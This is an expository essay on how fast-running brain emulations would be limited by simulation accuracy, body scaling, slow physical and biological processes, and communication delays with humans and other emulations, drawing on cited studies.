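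Adding processors helps much more with the extra cells than with the extra steps. Swinburne (2024), in *ParSplice*, explains that molecular dynamics can use twice as many processors to simulate twice as many atoms, but gains little from using them to simulate the same atoms for longer, because each step has to wait for the one before. Even the climate model, which divides well among processors, ran only 4.5 times faster on ten times as many chips. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) reports a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms on 12,000 nodes of a supercomputer. With less than one atom per core on average, there was little left to divide among more processors, and the simulation still ran about 580 billion times slower than real time.

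ParSplice avoids the problem for some materials by simulating many short stretches of time in parallel and joining them end to end. This works best when the atoms stay in one arrangement for a long time before jumping to another.

An emulation at s = 1000 would presumably have faster computers than these, since its own brain needs them. If the brain model used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, its hardware would have to compute each one in 0.1 microseconds. If the same hardware could also complete a molecular step in that time, it would be 17 times faster than Anton 3, and the folding protein would take about 14 hours, or a year and a half of subjective time instead of 27 years. Those 14 hours are still some 50 million times longer than the real molecule takes. To match the molecule, a computer would have to finish every step in 2 femtoseconds, in which light travels less than a thousandth of a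 millimetre.

### Approximations that save time

Biologists can simulate a whole cell because they leave out most of the atoms. Even at the speed Anton 3 reaches with a million atoms, far fewer than a cell contains, simulating 105 minutes in the life of JCVI-syn3A would take over 170,000 years. The cell model instead averages the behaviour of individual molecules. An older model of another bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, was more simplified and ran faster. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, the model split the cell into 28 modules, solved each separately in one-second steps, and took ten hours on 128 processor cores to simulate a division, about as long as the real cell takes to divide.

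Leaving details out of a simulation can distort the quantity the experimenter wants. A common shortcut is to treat a cluster of atoms as a single bead. According to the review *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (2026), this changes the energy barriers between arrangements, so it is unclear whether such models give the right rates for processes such as diffusion. Such a model might correctly predict where a drug molecule ends up but not how long it takes to get there.

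Another approach is to train a program to approximate the slow part of the calculation. The forces between atoms come from quantum mechanics, which is slow to compute. Researchers can do the slow calculation for a sample of atomic arrangements, fit a flexible formula or neural network to the results, and then use the fitted version instead. This is worthwhile when a simulation needs the same kind of calculation billions of times and rarely strays from the kinds of arrangement in the sample.

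*Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports a median speed of 109 million atom-steps per second across 106 test runs with learned force fields on a single graphics card, an RTX 5090. The best result was 195 million, for 404,352 atoms of lead telluride, or about 480 steps a second. At 1 femtosecond per step, that would cover roughly 42 nanoseconds a day. The copper simulation covered 149 nanoseconds on 12,000 nodes. The comparison is loose because the two programs handle different materials with different force fields, but it shows how much faster a simulation can run with a formula that needs little computation. Such a formula doesn't lengthen the steps, though, and the simulated atoms still move about two trillion times slower than real ones.

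These figures measure only speed, and a wrong force field runs just as fast as a right one. The risk of error is greatest outside the data the force field was fitted to. For example, suppose a program learns from pendulum swings of up to 20 degrees either side of vertical that the time for a swing depends only on the pendulum's length. Within that range, its predictions are off by at most 0.8%. At 90 degrees, a real swing takes 18% longer than predicted, and at 170 degrees it takes 2.4 times as long. The program's user would have found no sign of these errors in the original data. Someone who knows the physics can calculate them in advance. Experiments are most useful for new materials, but an emulated chemist testing a truly new material could not calculate the force field's errors in advance.

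### What still has to be measured

A simulation computes the consequences of what its makers put into it, and those consequences can be surprising. For example, models of the cell JCVI-syn3A showed that it spends more energy on pumping substances across its membrane than on anything else. But the models could produce that result only because other people had measured the cell.

The researchers who simulated the minimal cell had already measured a great deal about it. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (Thornburg, Melo and colleagues, 2019) used measured reaction rates and a count of the cell's proteins. The 2026 version, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues), also used fluorescence images to constrain how the cell grows. According to Yates, laboratory work established how far the DNA gets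 copied and that the cell divides symmetrically. The simulated life cycle matched the real one to within two minutes on average. That is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of predictive power because the researchers had repeatedly tested and refined the model against experiments.

Some of the missing information is about mechanisms. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that an earlier model of the same cell left 30 essential genes with unknown functions. The cell dies without these genes, but no amount of computing with the model could have revealed what they do. Researchers later assigned functions to all 452 protein-coding genes by comparing them with related genes and predicting the proteins' shapes. Much of that work needed no new experiment on the cell, which favours computation. However, the comparisons depended on what biologists had learned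 about other organisms, and the work produced probable functions rather than measured reaction rates. *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024) says that the functions and rates of all the proteins are still not available "even for a minimal cell".

If a simulation is missing one number, its user can try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes. If it hardly changes, nobody needs to measure the number. Ten unknown numbers with ten values each give ten billion combinations, so the user has to find a more efficient search or go back to the laboratory. A missing mechanism is worse because the user doesn't know what to vary.

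Human responses are a partial exception, because an emulation is itself a model of a human. A designer who wants to know whether people find a chair comfortable or a joke funny could ask a few hundred fast emulations. The answers would be useful only if the emulations resembled those people, and the first people to volunteer for brain scanning may not be typical. Emulations would be poor subjects for a drug trial. They could report how a simulated drug affected the brain if the brain model included the right chemistry, but a simulated liver would respond only in ways its programmers already knew about.

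### Engineering with known physics

An engineer could reply that most practical work relies on what is already known. A bridge designer doesn't need a new law of mechanics and can look up the strength of steel in a handbook. If the relevant physics is known and somebody has already measured the materials, simulation can replace a large share of the physical tests.

Chip design is the best example. A designer cannot cheaply build a processor, find a mistake in its logic and build another. *FoldSim* (2026) explains that designers check the circuits in simulation before fabrication, often for millions or billions of cycles. According to *CCSS* (2025), this takes over 24% of total development time. At Chen and colleagues' speed, simulating a billion cycles of XiangShan takes about 42 hours, or almost five subjective years at s = 1000. The finished chip would run them in half a second, but if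 a factory took three months to make it, the designer would wait 250 subjective years. The designer can also run thousands of separate tests side by side, so having many computers would help more here than with protein folding.

Simulation works well for chips because engineers have made the hardware predictable. They design each logic gate to give one of two outputs, and manufacturers reject chips whose gates do not. A simulation can therefore ignore the motion of electrons and still predict the logic correctly. Studying overheating and manufacturing defects requires other models and tests of real silicon.

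Racing teams have less control over their materials. Track tests are expensive and risky, so according to Musiu and colleagues, teams often develop their software in simulation and reserve their limited track time for fine-tuning. They can also simulate manoeuvres that would be unsafe on a real track, or start work before the car is available. But the model's tyre constants come from forces and slip estimated on a moving car, and its steering and brake delays come from recorded data. The road surface initially comes from an existing simulator's track file, but if the simulated and measured results differ too much, the team refines it with a map built from the car's laser measurements. A count of the track days saved would be better evidence than this description, but it seems common in engineering to take some measurements first, then simulate a great deal, and run a few physical tests at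 the end.

Simulation can therefore replace experiments much better in design than in discovery, even within one industry. Emulated engineers could write and debug the logic of a new processor with almost no contact with the physical world. But their colleagues developing smaller transistors would need to know how an untried material behaves when a factory deposits it in a layer a few atoms thick, so they would have to wait for the factory to make the wafers.

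## Acting on the physical world from a faster mind

A glass that slides off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor 0.39 seconds later. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react, which leaves about 0.19 seconds to move an arm. An emulation at s = 1000 with a full-size robot arm has six and a half subjective minutes to watch the glass fall and plan the catch. It can start the arm almost at once, so the arm has about twice as long to reach the glass. Running the emulation faster would add almost nothing, because the motors limit how quickly the arm accelerates. An emulation at s = 5 would react in 0.04 seconds and gain four fifths of the same extra time.

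A smaller arm could move faster, so the emulation's owner might do better to change the body than to speed up the brain.

### A body to match the mind

Hanson bases his argument for matching brain speed to body size on how limbs swing. Suppose a limb tends to swing back and forth four times a second. If the brain takes a second to react, the limb has swung four times before the correction arrives, and the correction may push it the wrong way. If the brain reacts in a hundredth of a second, the limb will usually have hardly moved. Such a fast brain would seldom be worth its cost, so the best reaction time is close to the body's shortest natural period.

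An emulation running at s times human speed needs a body whose natural periods are s times shorter than a human's, and Hanson concludes that the body should be smaller by the same factor. For s = 1000, he gives a height of about a millimetre. Scaling down a person 1.7 metres tall gives 1.7 millimetres.

The argument assumes that natural periods shrink in proportion to length, which is true of elastic vibrations. *Scaling the tail beat frequency and swimming speed in underwater undulatory swimming* (2023) gives the natural bending frequency of an elastic beam as

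f ∝ (R / L²) × √(E / ρ),

where R is the beam's radius, L its length, E its stiffness and ρ its density. If the beam keeps its shape, R shrinks along with L and f is proportional to 1 / L. A bone or a metal strut a thousand times smaller vibrates a thousand times faster.

Meyer-Vernet and Rospars (2015), in *How fast do living organisms move*, estimate that the time a muscle needs to swing a limb through a fixed angle is proportional to the limb's length. This is because a muscle's force depends on its cross-section, which shrinks more slowly than the weight it has to move as limbs get smaller.

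Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*, model a leg that swings freely under gravity as a pendulum with frequency √(mgd / I), where m is the mass, g is gravity, d is the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass and I is the moment of inertia. For a leg of length L, d is proportional to L and I to mL², so the mass cancels and the frequency is proportional to √(g / L). A leg a thousand times shorter therefore swings only √1000, or about 32, times faster.

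Oke and colleagues tested this in simulation with two walking robots that have only one motor each. They scaled both designs to leg lengths between 2 centimetres and 1.2 metres, and walking speed rose with the square root of leg length, as the pendulum formula predicts. The smaller of the two real robots, Zippy, has legs 2.5 centimetres long. By the same formula, its natural stride is about six times quicker than a similar robot's with one-metre legs, so it would walk at a comfortable pace for an emulation at s = 6. To walk at a comfortable pace, an emulation at s = 1000 would need legs a million times shorter than a person's, or slightly under a thousandth of a millimetre.

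With better materials, the body might not have to shrink as much. The beam formula includes √(E / ρ), which is about three times higher for carbon fibre than for bone. At s = 5, a designer could therefore get much of the required stiffness from the material and keep the body large enough to use ordinary tools, but at s = 1000 nearly all of the change has to come from shrinking the body.

### Gravity a thousand times weaker

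To an emulation in a matching body, gravity feels s times weaker. A person of height H falls with an acceleration of g / H body lengths per second squared. A body of height H / s falls at gs / H body lengths per second squared by the clock. Each clock second contains s subjective seconds, so the acceleration in subjective terms is

(gs / H) / s² = (g / H) / s.

*Comprehensive scaling laws across animals, microorganisms and plants* (Liu, Priya and James, 2025) derives the same result from the equations for solids and fluids. For one organism to move as an exact scaled copy of another, with lengths multiplied by λ and times by α, gravity must be multiplied by λ / α². If λ and α are both 1/1000, gravity would have to be a thousand times stronger than Earth's. The required stiffness of the materials does not change, which is why Hanson's rule works for bones and struts, but real air would be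 a thousand times too viscous.

| | Person | Body for s = 5 | Body for s = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.7 metres | 34 centimetres | 1.7 millimetres |
| Mass, at human density | 70 kilograms | 560 grams | 70 micrograms |
| Gravity as it feels | Normal | A fifth of normal, slightly more than on the Moon | A thousandth of normal, as on a small asteroid |
| Free swing of a leg, forward and back, in subjective time | 1.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 51 seconds |
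| Fall from its own height, in subjective time | 0.6 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 19 seconds |

The body for s = 5 could move much as astronauts did on the Moon. At s = 1000, a firm push with the legs would keep the body in the air for several subjective minutes, so it would need feet that grip, like an insect's.

### What a millimetre body could do

Small bodies are strong for their weight. Ho (2009) writes in biomechanics class notes that an ant can lift up to twenty times its own weight, while people struggle to lift half of theirs. Based on geometry alone, someone who could lift their own weight would be able to lift a thousand times their weight after shrinking to 1.7 millimetres. That load would be only 70 milligrams, or about three grains of rice. Pressing a keyboard key takes about 50 grams of force, so roughly 700 of these bodies would have to push together.

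Emulations in tiny bodies would be better at work on their own scale. A human cell 20 micrometres across would be like a marble to them, and they could get inside machinery that no hand can reach. They could survive a fall from any height, because air resistance would limit their speed to 1 or 2 metres per second. But a draught of that speed could carry them off, which fits Hanson's remark that winds would seem stronger.

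Water would make walking harder for a very small body. Glen McHale notes in the abstract of a University of Edinburgh seminar that surface tension becomes more important than gravity as objects become small. A wet foot 0.26 millimetres long would stick to the floor with a force of about 75 times the weight of the whole body. The legs could pull it free, but the emulation would have to learn to walk on a floor where dampness affects its movement more than its weight does.

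The eyes would be nearly useless if they kept human proportions. A pupil 3 micrometres wide is only about five wavelengths of light across, so light would spread as it passed through and blur details finer than about 13 degrees, slightly more than the width of a fist at arm's length. Normal human sight is nearly 800 times sharper. The eye would also collect only a millionth as much light per clock second as a human eye, and each subjective second would last a thousandth of a clock second. In full sunlight, it would receive about as much light per subjective second as a human eye does on an overcast, moonless night. The emulation would need much larger eyes for its size, or a view from fixed cameras and microscopes around its workplace.

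Changing only the size of a body is therefore not enough. According to *A Matter of Scales*, a text on biological scaling, changing only an animal's size also produces a design that is not viable. In a small robot, some parts may also not fit. Oke and colleagues report that Zippy had no room for the sensor that its larger relative used to control its leg position, so its designers used mechanical stops and switched the motor fully one way and then the other.

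### Power for quick movements

Moving a limb quickly once is easier than doing it repeatedly. Meyer-Vernet and Rospars compared running and swimming species from bacteria to whales and found that top speeds cluster around ten body lengths per second, within a factor of ten either way. They attribute this to the power available from muscle, which exerts about 200,000 newtons per square metre and delivers at most about 2,000 watts per kilogram. Neither figure changes much with the animal's size, so an ostrich or a mite that moves one body length per step can take about ten steps a second.

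This is a serious problem for Hanson's rule. A 4-millimetre ant runs at 15 body lengths a second, which is fast for an animal. At that rate, an emulation at s = 1000 would take 67 subjective seconds to move one body length. In a 1.7-millimetre body, it would take four and a half subjective days to cross a 10-metre-wide room. At a human walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the crossing would take two subjective hours.

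At that pace the body would cover about 820 body lengths a second, some 80 times the typical maximum for an animal. By Meyer-Vernet and Rospars's reasoning, it would therefore need motors with about 80 times as much power per kilogram as muscle. It could make a single quick movement with less powerful motors. A flea, which is about the size of this body, jumps by slowly loading a spring and releasing it in about a millisecond, or one subjective second at s = 1000, but it has to reload the spring before it can jump again.

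Animals support a weaker version of the rule. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) notes that larger mammals have longer nerve delays, heavier body segments and proportionally weaker muscles. According to *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, the delay between sensing and acting grows with mass to the power 0.21, the time needed to reposition a limb with mass to the power 0.28, and the time needed to recover balance with mass to the power 0.35. At a billionth of human mass, these exponents give delays 78, 330 and 1,400 times shorter than a human's. Extending a rule for mammals to a body tens of thousands of times lighter than a shrew is risky, but all three figures are well above the factor of 32 for a swinging leg.

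No animal's mind seems to run anywhere near a thousand times faster than a human's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used 13 measures, including reaction times, to estimate that the subjective experience of time varies between species by at most a factor of 100, with humans about midway. The quickest animals would then be only about ten times faster than people. Perhaps nerves cannot go much faster, or perhaps small bodies have too little power to make use of a faster brain. An emulation avoids the limit on nerve speed but still faces the limit on bodily power.

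### Where the computer would sit

The computer could not fit inside the body. A human brain scaled down a thousand times in each direction has a volume of about 0.0012 cubic millimetres. That would leave each of its 100 trillion synapses 12 cubic nanometres, enough for a few hundred atoms. Heat would be a worse problem. If the hardware used as much energy per subjective second as a living brain, it would give off 20,000 watts at s = 1000. Hanson expects special low-energy hardware to need much less, but even one watt would be far too much for something smaller than a grain of sand.

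The emulation would therefore have to control the body remotely, from a computer close enough for signals to arrive in time. The quickest human reflexes take about 30 milliseconds. At a speedup of s = 1000, that shrinks to 30 microseconds, in which light can travel 4.5 kilometres and back. After allowing for computing time, the computer should probably be in the same building as the body or the next one.

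The connection has to carry a lot of data. A million-pixel camera that records 30 frames per subjective second would record 30,000 frames per clock second and produce about 240 billion bits a second before compression. Fixed cameras could send this data through cables. The small body would then only have to receive commands and report touch and limb position, which is much more realistic for a radio in a body 1.7 millimetres tall.

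### Processes that no small body hastens

Moving faster can get a sample into an incubator sooner, but it doesn't make the cells grow faster. The table gives typical round figures for several processes that researchers and engineers often wait for.

| Process | Clock time | At s = 5 | At s = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria dividing in good conditions | 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 weeks |
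| Human cells dividing in a dish | 1 day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| A protein crystal growing | 1 week | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| A factory making an advanced chip | 3 months | 15 months | 250 years |
| A laboratory mouse living out its life | 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 2,500 years |
| Five-year follow-up of patients in a cancer trial | 5 years | 25 years | 5,000 years |

Chemistry limits even fast-growing bacteria such as *E. coli*. Its DNA has about 4.6 million letters, and two sets of enzymes copy it outwards from one starting point at roughly 1,000 letters a second each, so a full copy takes nearly 40 minutes. The bacteria can divide every 20 minutes only because they start the next copy before finishing the last. At s = 1000, an emulation watching one of these enzymes would see it add about one letter per subjective second.

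Crystals grow as molecules settle into place one after another. A more concentrated solution speeds this up, but it tends to produce many small or flawed crystals instead of one good one. Chips take months to make because a factory builds them in layers, through hundreds of steps that mostly have to happen in order. Wafers also spend much of that time waiting for machines. A factory could remove most of the waiting by keeping machines idle for urgent orders, at great expense, but it would still have to deposit each layer before etching it.

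In studies of ageing, the passage of time is part of the subject. A biologist could replace mice with fruit flies, which live for about two months, and cut the wait from 2,500 subjective years to about 160, but would learn less about mammals. Doctors make a similar trade when they measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long patients live. They get an answer sooner, but some drugs shrink tumours without lengthening lives.

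Deliveries cause waits too. A van that takes half an hour to cross a city takes three subjective weeks at s = 1000. Hanson expects slow transport to encourage very local production, so an emulated chemist might keep a large stock of reagents or make them on the spot.

### Smaller and faster apparatus

Some equipment gets faster when it gets smaller. Asimov Press' *Fast Biology* gives a general rule that something half as big changes twice as fast. This fits elastic parts, such as the vibrating probe that some microscopes use to scan a surface by touch. A probe made ten times smaller in every dimension vibrates ten times faster and can scan more quickly.

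Heating and mixing speed up even more as size shrinks. Liu and colleagues illustrate scaling with heat conduction along a bar, which depends on kT / L², where k describes how easily heat spreads, T is time and L is length. To keep this quantity constant, T has to shrink with the square of L. A sample ten times smaller in each direction therefore warms through a hundred times faster, and one 32 times smaller about a thousand times faster. Molecules diffuse by the same rule. If a step is slow because heat or chemicals have to spread through a flask, doing it in a channel a fraction of a millimetre wide could make it fast enough for an emulation at s = 1000.

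Using smaller samples shortens the wait only until the chemistry becomes the slowest step. Machines copy DNA in a test tube by heating and cooling it about 30 times. A tiny sample changes temperature almost immediately, but by the usual laboratory rule the enzyme still needs about a minute to copy 1,000 letters. That minute is nearly 17 subjective hours at s = 1000. Splitting a dish of cells among a thousand tiny chambers would not make the cells divide sooner, since each cell would still be the same size.

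The best candidates for speeding up by miniaturization are mechanical tests, heating, mixing and chemical reactions that are fast once the ingredients meet. An emulated engineer developing tiny mechanical parts could build and test them about as fast as they could think, provided the tools were tiny too. A full-size bridge would still sway at its usual frequency, and engineers could learn only some of what they need from a scale model, because gravity and viscosity do not scale with size.

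### Automated laboratories

Much of the delay in an ordinary laboratory comes between processes, when samples wait overnight for a technician or results wait for someone to read them. If a chemical reaction takes four hours, staff who work eight hours a day, five days a week, can finish ten reactions a week by running them one after another. A robot that worked around the clock and needed no time for loading could finish 42.

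A fast emulation would also reduce the time spent deciding what to do next. If the results need four hours of thought, the emulation finishes in 14 clock seconds at s = 1000, or 48 minutes at s = 5. The robot can then start the next reaction almost immediately.

Both improvements shorten the wait for a series of experiments by a useful but limited amount, because the reaction itself still takes four hours, or five and a half subjective months at s = 1000, and a better robot cannot reduce that. A full-size robot arm that takes ten seconds to carry a tray between machines also keeps the emulation waiting for nearly three subjective hours. A laboratory for fast emulations would therefore have a strong reason to move droplets through small channels instead of trays through rooms.

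### Many experiments at once

A laboratory with enough equipment can also run its experiments in parallel. A hundred independent tests that each take a week would then finish in one week instead of a hundred. When one test depends on the result of another, the researcher has to decide how much equipment to use to save time.

Suppose an emulated biologist is looking for the lowest of 1,000 doses that has an effect, and each test takes a week. Assume also that at least one dose works and that every higher dose works as well. The biologist has several options:

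| Plan | Tests | Clock time | Subjective time at s = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the middle dose, discard half the range, repeat | 10 | 10 weeks | 192 years |
| Test 31 spaced doses, then 31 within the gap that remains | 62 | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| Test every dose but the highest at once | 999 | 1 week | 19 years |

The second plan needs about six times as many tests as the first and takes a fifth of the time. The third needs 16 times as many tests as the second to save one more week. A fast mind makes the wasteful plans more attractive, because its owner pays for the waiting time as well as the tests. The mind can also think through every likely result and design the next round of tests before the current one has finished.

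Enrolling more patients can shorten some clinical trials. Suppose doctors need to see 200 strokes to judge a drug, and 2% of patients have one each year. They would wait about ten years with 1,000 patients, but about one year with 10,000. This works when the drug acts quickly and the delay comes from strokes being rare. If the drug takes five years to have any effect, adding patients makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. Similarly, adding mice to a study of aging doesn't make them age faster.

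### Pausing or slowing down

When an emulation has nothing to do until an experiment finishes, its operator can save the state of its brain and body and restart them when the result arrives. To the emulation, the result seems to arrive as soon as the experiment starts. Running the emulation through a week's wait at s = 1000 would take as much computing as running it for 19 years at s = 1, whereas during a pause the operator pays only to store the saved state. The experiment still ends on the same day.

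Slowing down does the same for tasks that need continuous attention. An emulation guiding a full-size robot through a repair could drop to s = 1, where the robot's arm feels natural, and speed up again whenever it needed to think. The arm's speed still determines how long the repair takes. Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed temporarily like this.

The operator also has to decide when to wake a paused emulation. A sensor can raise an alarm when the temperature drifts, but only if someone anticipated that fault. Alternatively, the emulation can wake once every minute of clock time and examine the scene for one subjective minute. At s = 1000, each look takes 0.06 seconds of clock time, and a week of looks adds up to a week of subjective time, the same as watching continuously at s = 1. The emulation would miss anything that began and ended between looks.

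Pausing also has a social drawback. If an emulation pauses for a week while its colleagues keep running at s = 1000, they will be about 19 subjective years older when it wakes and may have forgotten the purpose of the experiment.

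## Talking with slower people and with other emulations

An experiment can run unattended for a week, but people in a conversation have to respond every few seconds. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, found much the same pattern of response times in ten languages from around the world. The typical gap is about 0.2 seconds. For yes-or-no questions, the averages range from 0.007 seconds in Japanese to 0.47 seconds in Danish, according to Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. Some communities may be slower. *Expanded transition spaces* gives an average of 0.75 seconds for questions in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language.

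People need more than 0.6 seconds to prepare even a single word, so they can answer this quickly only by predicting how the other person's sentence will end and preparing a reply while still listening. In experiments, a silence of 0.6 seconds or more made listeners suspect that the answer would be unwelcome. Levinson and Torreira describe a telephone caller who asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds, and answered his own question with "Probably not."

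A fast emulation would experience these intervals as follows:

| Human event | Clock time | At s = 5 | At s = 1000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before an answer | 0.2 seconds | 1 second | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2.3 days |
| One sentence | 5 seconds | 25 seconds | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| Telephone call | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 week | 19 years |
| Night's sleep | 8 hours | 40 hours | 333 days | 913 years |

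At s = 3, an ordinary gap between turns lasts 0.6 subjective seconds, so every human answer might sound slightly reluctant to the emulation. The human need not notice anything odd if software slows the emulation's speech to normal speed. At s = 1000, the emulation has over three subjective minutes to choose its words during an ordinary gap, and ten before its silence seems reluctant to the human. But a sentence that lasts five seconds for the human takes 83 subjective minutes to play.

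Few emulations would stay on a live call with a human, because it would be easier to do other work, read a transcript of what the human said and write back. If a person answers an email in an hour, an emulation running 1,000 times faster waits about six subjective weeks for the reply, roughly the time a sailing ship took to carry a letter across the Atlantic. An emulation would therefore ask several questions at once, say what it planned to do in the meantime, and explain which answers would change its plans.

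Space crews have made similar changes. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reports that crews with longer delays moved from voice and video to text, worded their messages more carefully, and wrote fewer but longer messages. *Digital Twin for Analog Mars Missions* describes AMADEE-24, a simulated Mars mission whose organisers allowed only text between the crew and the support centre, with a ten-minute delay.

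### Delayed conversation in spaceflight

Studies of crews with communication delays give some idea of what talking to slower people might be like. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that a turn in conversation lasts just under two seconds on average. An emulation therefore waits about 2.2 clock seconds for a human to answer and finish speaking. At s = 5 that is 11 subjective seconds, within the 4 to 14 second round trip that Parisi (2024) expects for signals during NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon. At s = 1000 the wait is 37 minutes, close to the 40-minute round trip when Mars is far from Earth.

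Researchers have tested delays of several lengths. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had a surgeon use a video link to teach eight students to stitch. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a study of three astronauts and 18 ground staff, and Karasinski and colleagues summarise its results. *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance* (Palinkas, Chou and colleagues) reports on emergencies acted out in an undersea habitat. For each delay, the table also gives the speed at which waiting for one human turn would take about as long.

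| Study | Delay | Speed with a similar wait | Task | Performance | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeam and colleagues | 4 seconds | s = 2 to 4 | Five stitches | 24.5 minutes instead of 13 | Instructor much more frustrated |
| Kintz and Palinkas | 50 seconds each way | s = 45 | Cleaning, maintenance, repairs and loading cargo | Poorer communication | Lower well-being, more stress |
| Palinkas and colleagues | 5 or 10 minutes each way | s = 270 or 550 | Simulated emergencies | Advice relied on outdated observations | Crew felt "on our own" |

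The students' stitching scored 4.6 out of 8 with the delay and 6.0 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with four students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The delay added nearly five minutes to the first stitch but just over one minute to the fourth, presumably because the students needed less instruction as they practised.

The space station result is harder to interpret. The astronauts did four tasks with the delay and six mostly different tasks without it, so the tasks themselves may account for part of the difference. Some tasks also required little talk with the ground. The astronauts said future studies should include more complex and urgent tasks, and more that need frequent discussion.

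Longer delays are not always more stressful. The undersea crew thought it made no difference whether a reply took five minutes or twenty. In a field simulation of Mars exploration, Stevens, Kobs Nawotniak and colleagues found that scientists on the ground made more "frantic" decisions with a delay of 5 minutes each way than with 15, and that at 5 minutes they still hoped to influence what the explorers were doing (*Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions*, 2019). Emulations might likewise find dealing with humans most exasperating at perhaps 50 to 300 times real time, where an answer comes too late for conversation but soon enough to be worth waiting for.

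Text and training seem to help people cope with delay. Karasinski and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which delay slowed teams that were repairing system failures, mainly when they communicated by voice. In another study, crews trained to organise delayed messages rated their contact with mission control about as effective on delayed days as on normal ones, while untrained crews rated it much lower.

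### Where the comparison fails

Everyone in these studies experienced time at the same rate. A five-minute briefing from Earth reaches Mars late, but it still takes five minutes to hear. At s = 1000, hearing the same briefing live from a human would take an emulation 83 subjective hours. The emulation could read a finished transcript quickly, but it would still have to wait for the human to speak or type the words.

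A delayed radio link also leaves both sides with outdated information, whereas a difference in speed leaves only the slower person's information badly out of date. A human's circumstances hardly change in 86 seconds, but an emulation at s = 1000 experiences a full subjective day in that time and may finish a job before the human has finished advising it.

The human also has too much to read. At 1,000 times real time, an emulation that writes one page per subjective hour produces 1,000 pages per clock hour, while a human might read 40. No space crew could send mission control that much text. The human would have to rely on summaries, probably written by the emulation, and might not know what the summaries left out.

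An emulation can also skip or shorten the wait by pausing or slowing down, whereas an astronaut has to live through the forty minutes between a question and its answer.

### Emulations at the same speed

Two emulations with the same speed factor can talk normally if they are close enough together. Suppose their computers are d metres apart. A signal from one to the other and back travels 2d metres, which takes 2d / c clock seconds, where c is the speed of light. The emulations experience a delay s times longer. If the longest acceptable delay is 0.1 subjective seconds, then

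s × 2d / c = 0.1, so d = c × 0.1 / (2s).

The choice of 0.1 seconds is reasonable, since Levinson and Torreira report that people don't perceive a gap or overlap shorter than 0.12 seconds. Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which shortens the distances:

| Speed factor | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
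| 5 | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 10 km |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 10 metres |

Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay. At s = 1,000,000, a network switch that takes one microsecond to pass on a message adds a subjective second, so emulations at that speed would need direct connections.

Conversation gets harder gradually beyond these distances. At s = 1000, two emulations 60 km apart would have a round-trip delay of 0.4 subjective seconds at light speed. Added to the ordinary gap of 0.2 seconds between turns, this makes a silence of 0.6 seconds, which is when listeners start to suspect reluctance. The two could still work together, but each might find the other a little cold until they got used to the delay.

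Higher speeds also leave fewer people to talk to. If emulations are spread evenly over a flat city, doubling their speed halves the distance over which they can talk, which leaves a quarter as many people within reach. Hanson expects that emulations slower than s = 1000 could talk across a whole city without moving their brains, and that faster ones would mostly be in the centre.

### Why speeds might cluster

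An emulation benefits from running at the same speed as the people it works with. Hanson therefore predicts that speeds would cluster around a few common values, each about eight times the one below, and that cities might have separate districts for different speeds. When emulations from neighbouring clusters talk, the slower speaker's 0.2-second gap before replying lasts 1.6 seconds for the faster one, and a two-second remark lasts 16 seconds.

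For an occasional conversation, the slower emulation could move briefly to faster hardware. Suppose an emulation at s = 125 needs to talk for ten subjective minutes with one at s = 1000. If the slower one speeds up, they finish in 0.6 clock seconds, and its usual colleagues wait 75 subjective seconds. If the faster one slows down, they finish in 4.8 clock seconds, and its colleagues wait 80 subjective minutes. The computing for ten subjective minutes costs about the same at either speed, so it usually makes sense to speed up the slower emulation.

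However, moving could take longer than talking. If each of a brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, copying the brain over a link that carries a trillion bytes a second takes 100 seconds. The emulation waiting at s = 1000 would experience this as about 28 hours. An operator could avoid most of the wait by keeping a recent copy beside the faster hardware and sending only the changes.

A living human cannot move to faster hardware, so a fast emulation could make a copy of itself to talk to the human at s = 1. Hanson expects emulations to make short-lived copies for many kinds of task. The copy would experience the conversation at a normal pace, but if the conversation lasted an hour, the original would wait six subjective weeks for the report.

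One objection is that fast emulations could simply talk to each other. Even on cheap land outside the city, a fast emulation might have thousands or millions of others to talk to, and it could slow down for the rare conversation with someone far away. The objection also applies to firms. In one of Hanson's examples, a chief executive runs 21 times faster than 64 managers and 256 workers. A critic proposed running everyone at 16 times the workers' speed instead. Four managers and 16 workers could then do the same amount of work, and the firm would store 21 minds instead of 321.

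Hanson replies that a task requires particular people, and if they are slow, having millions of others nearby does not help. He also thinks most tasks need to be done at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much earlier. Fast emulations that want to talk easily among themselves also have to crowd together, which makes their space more expensive.

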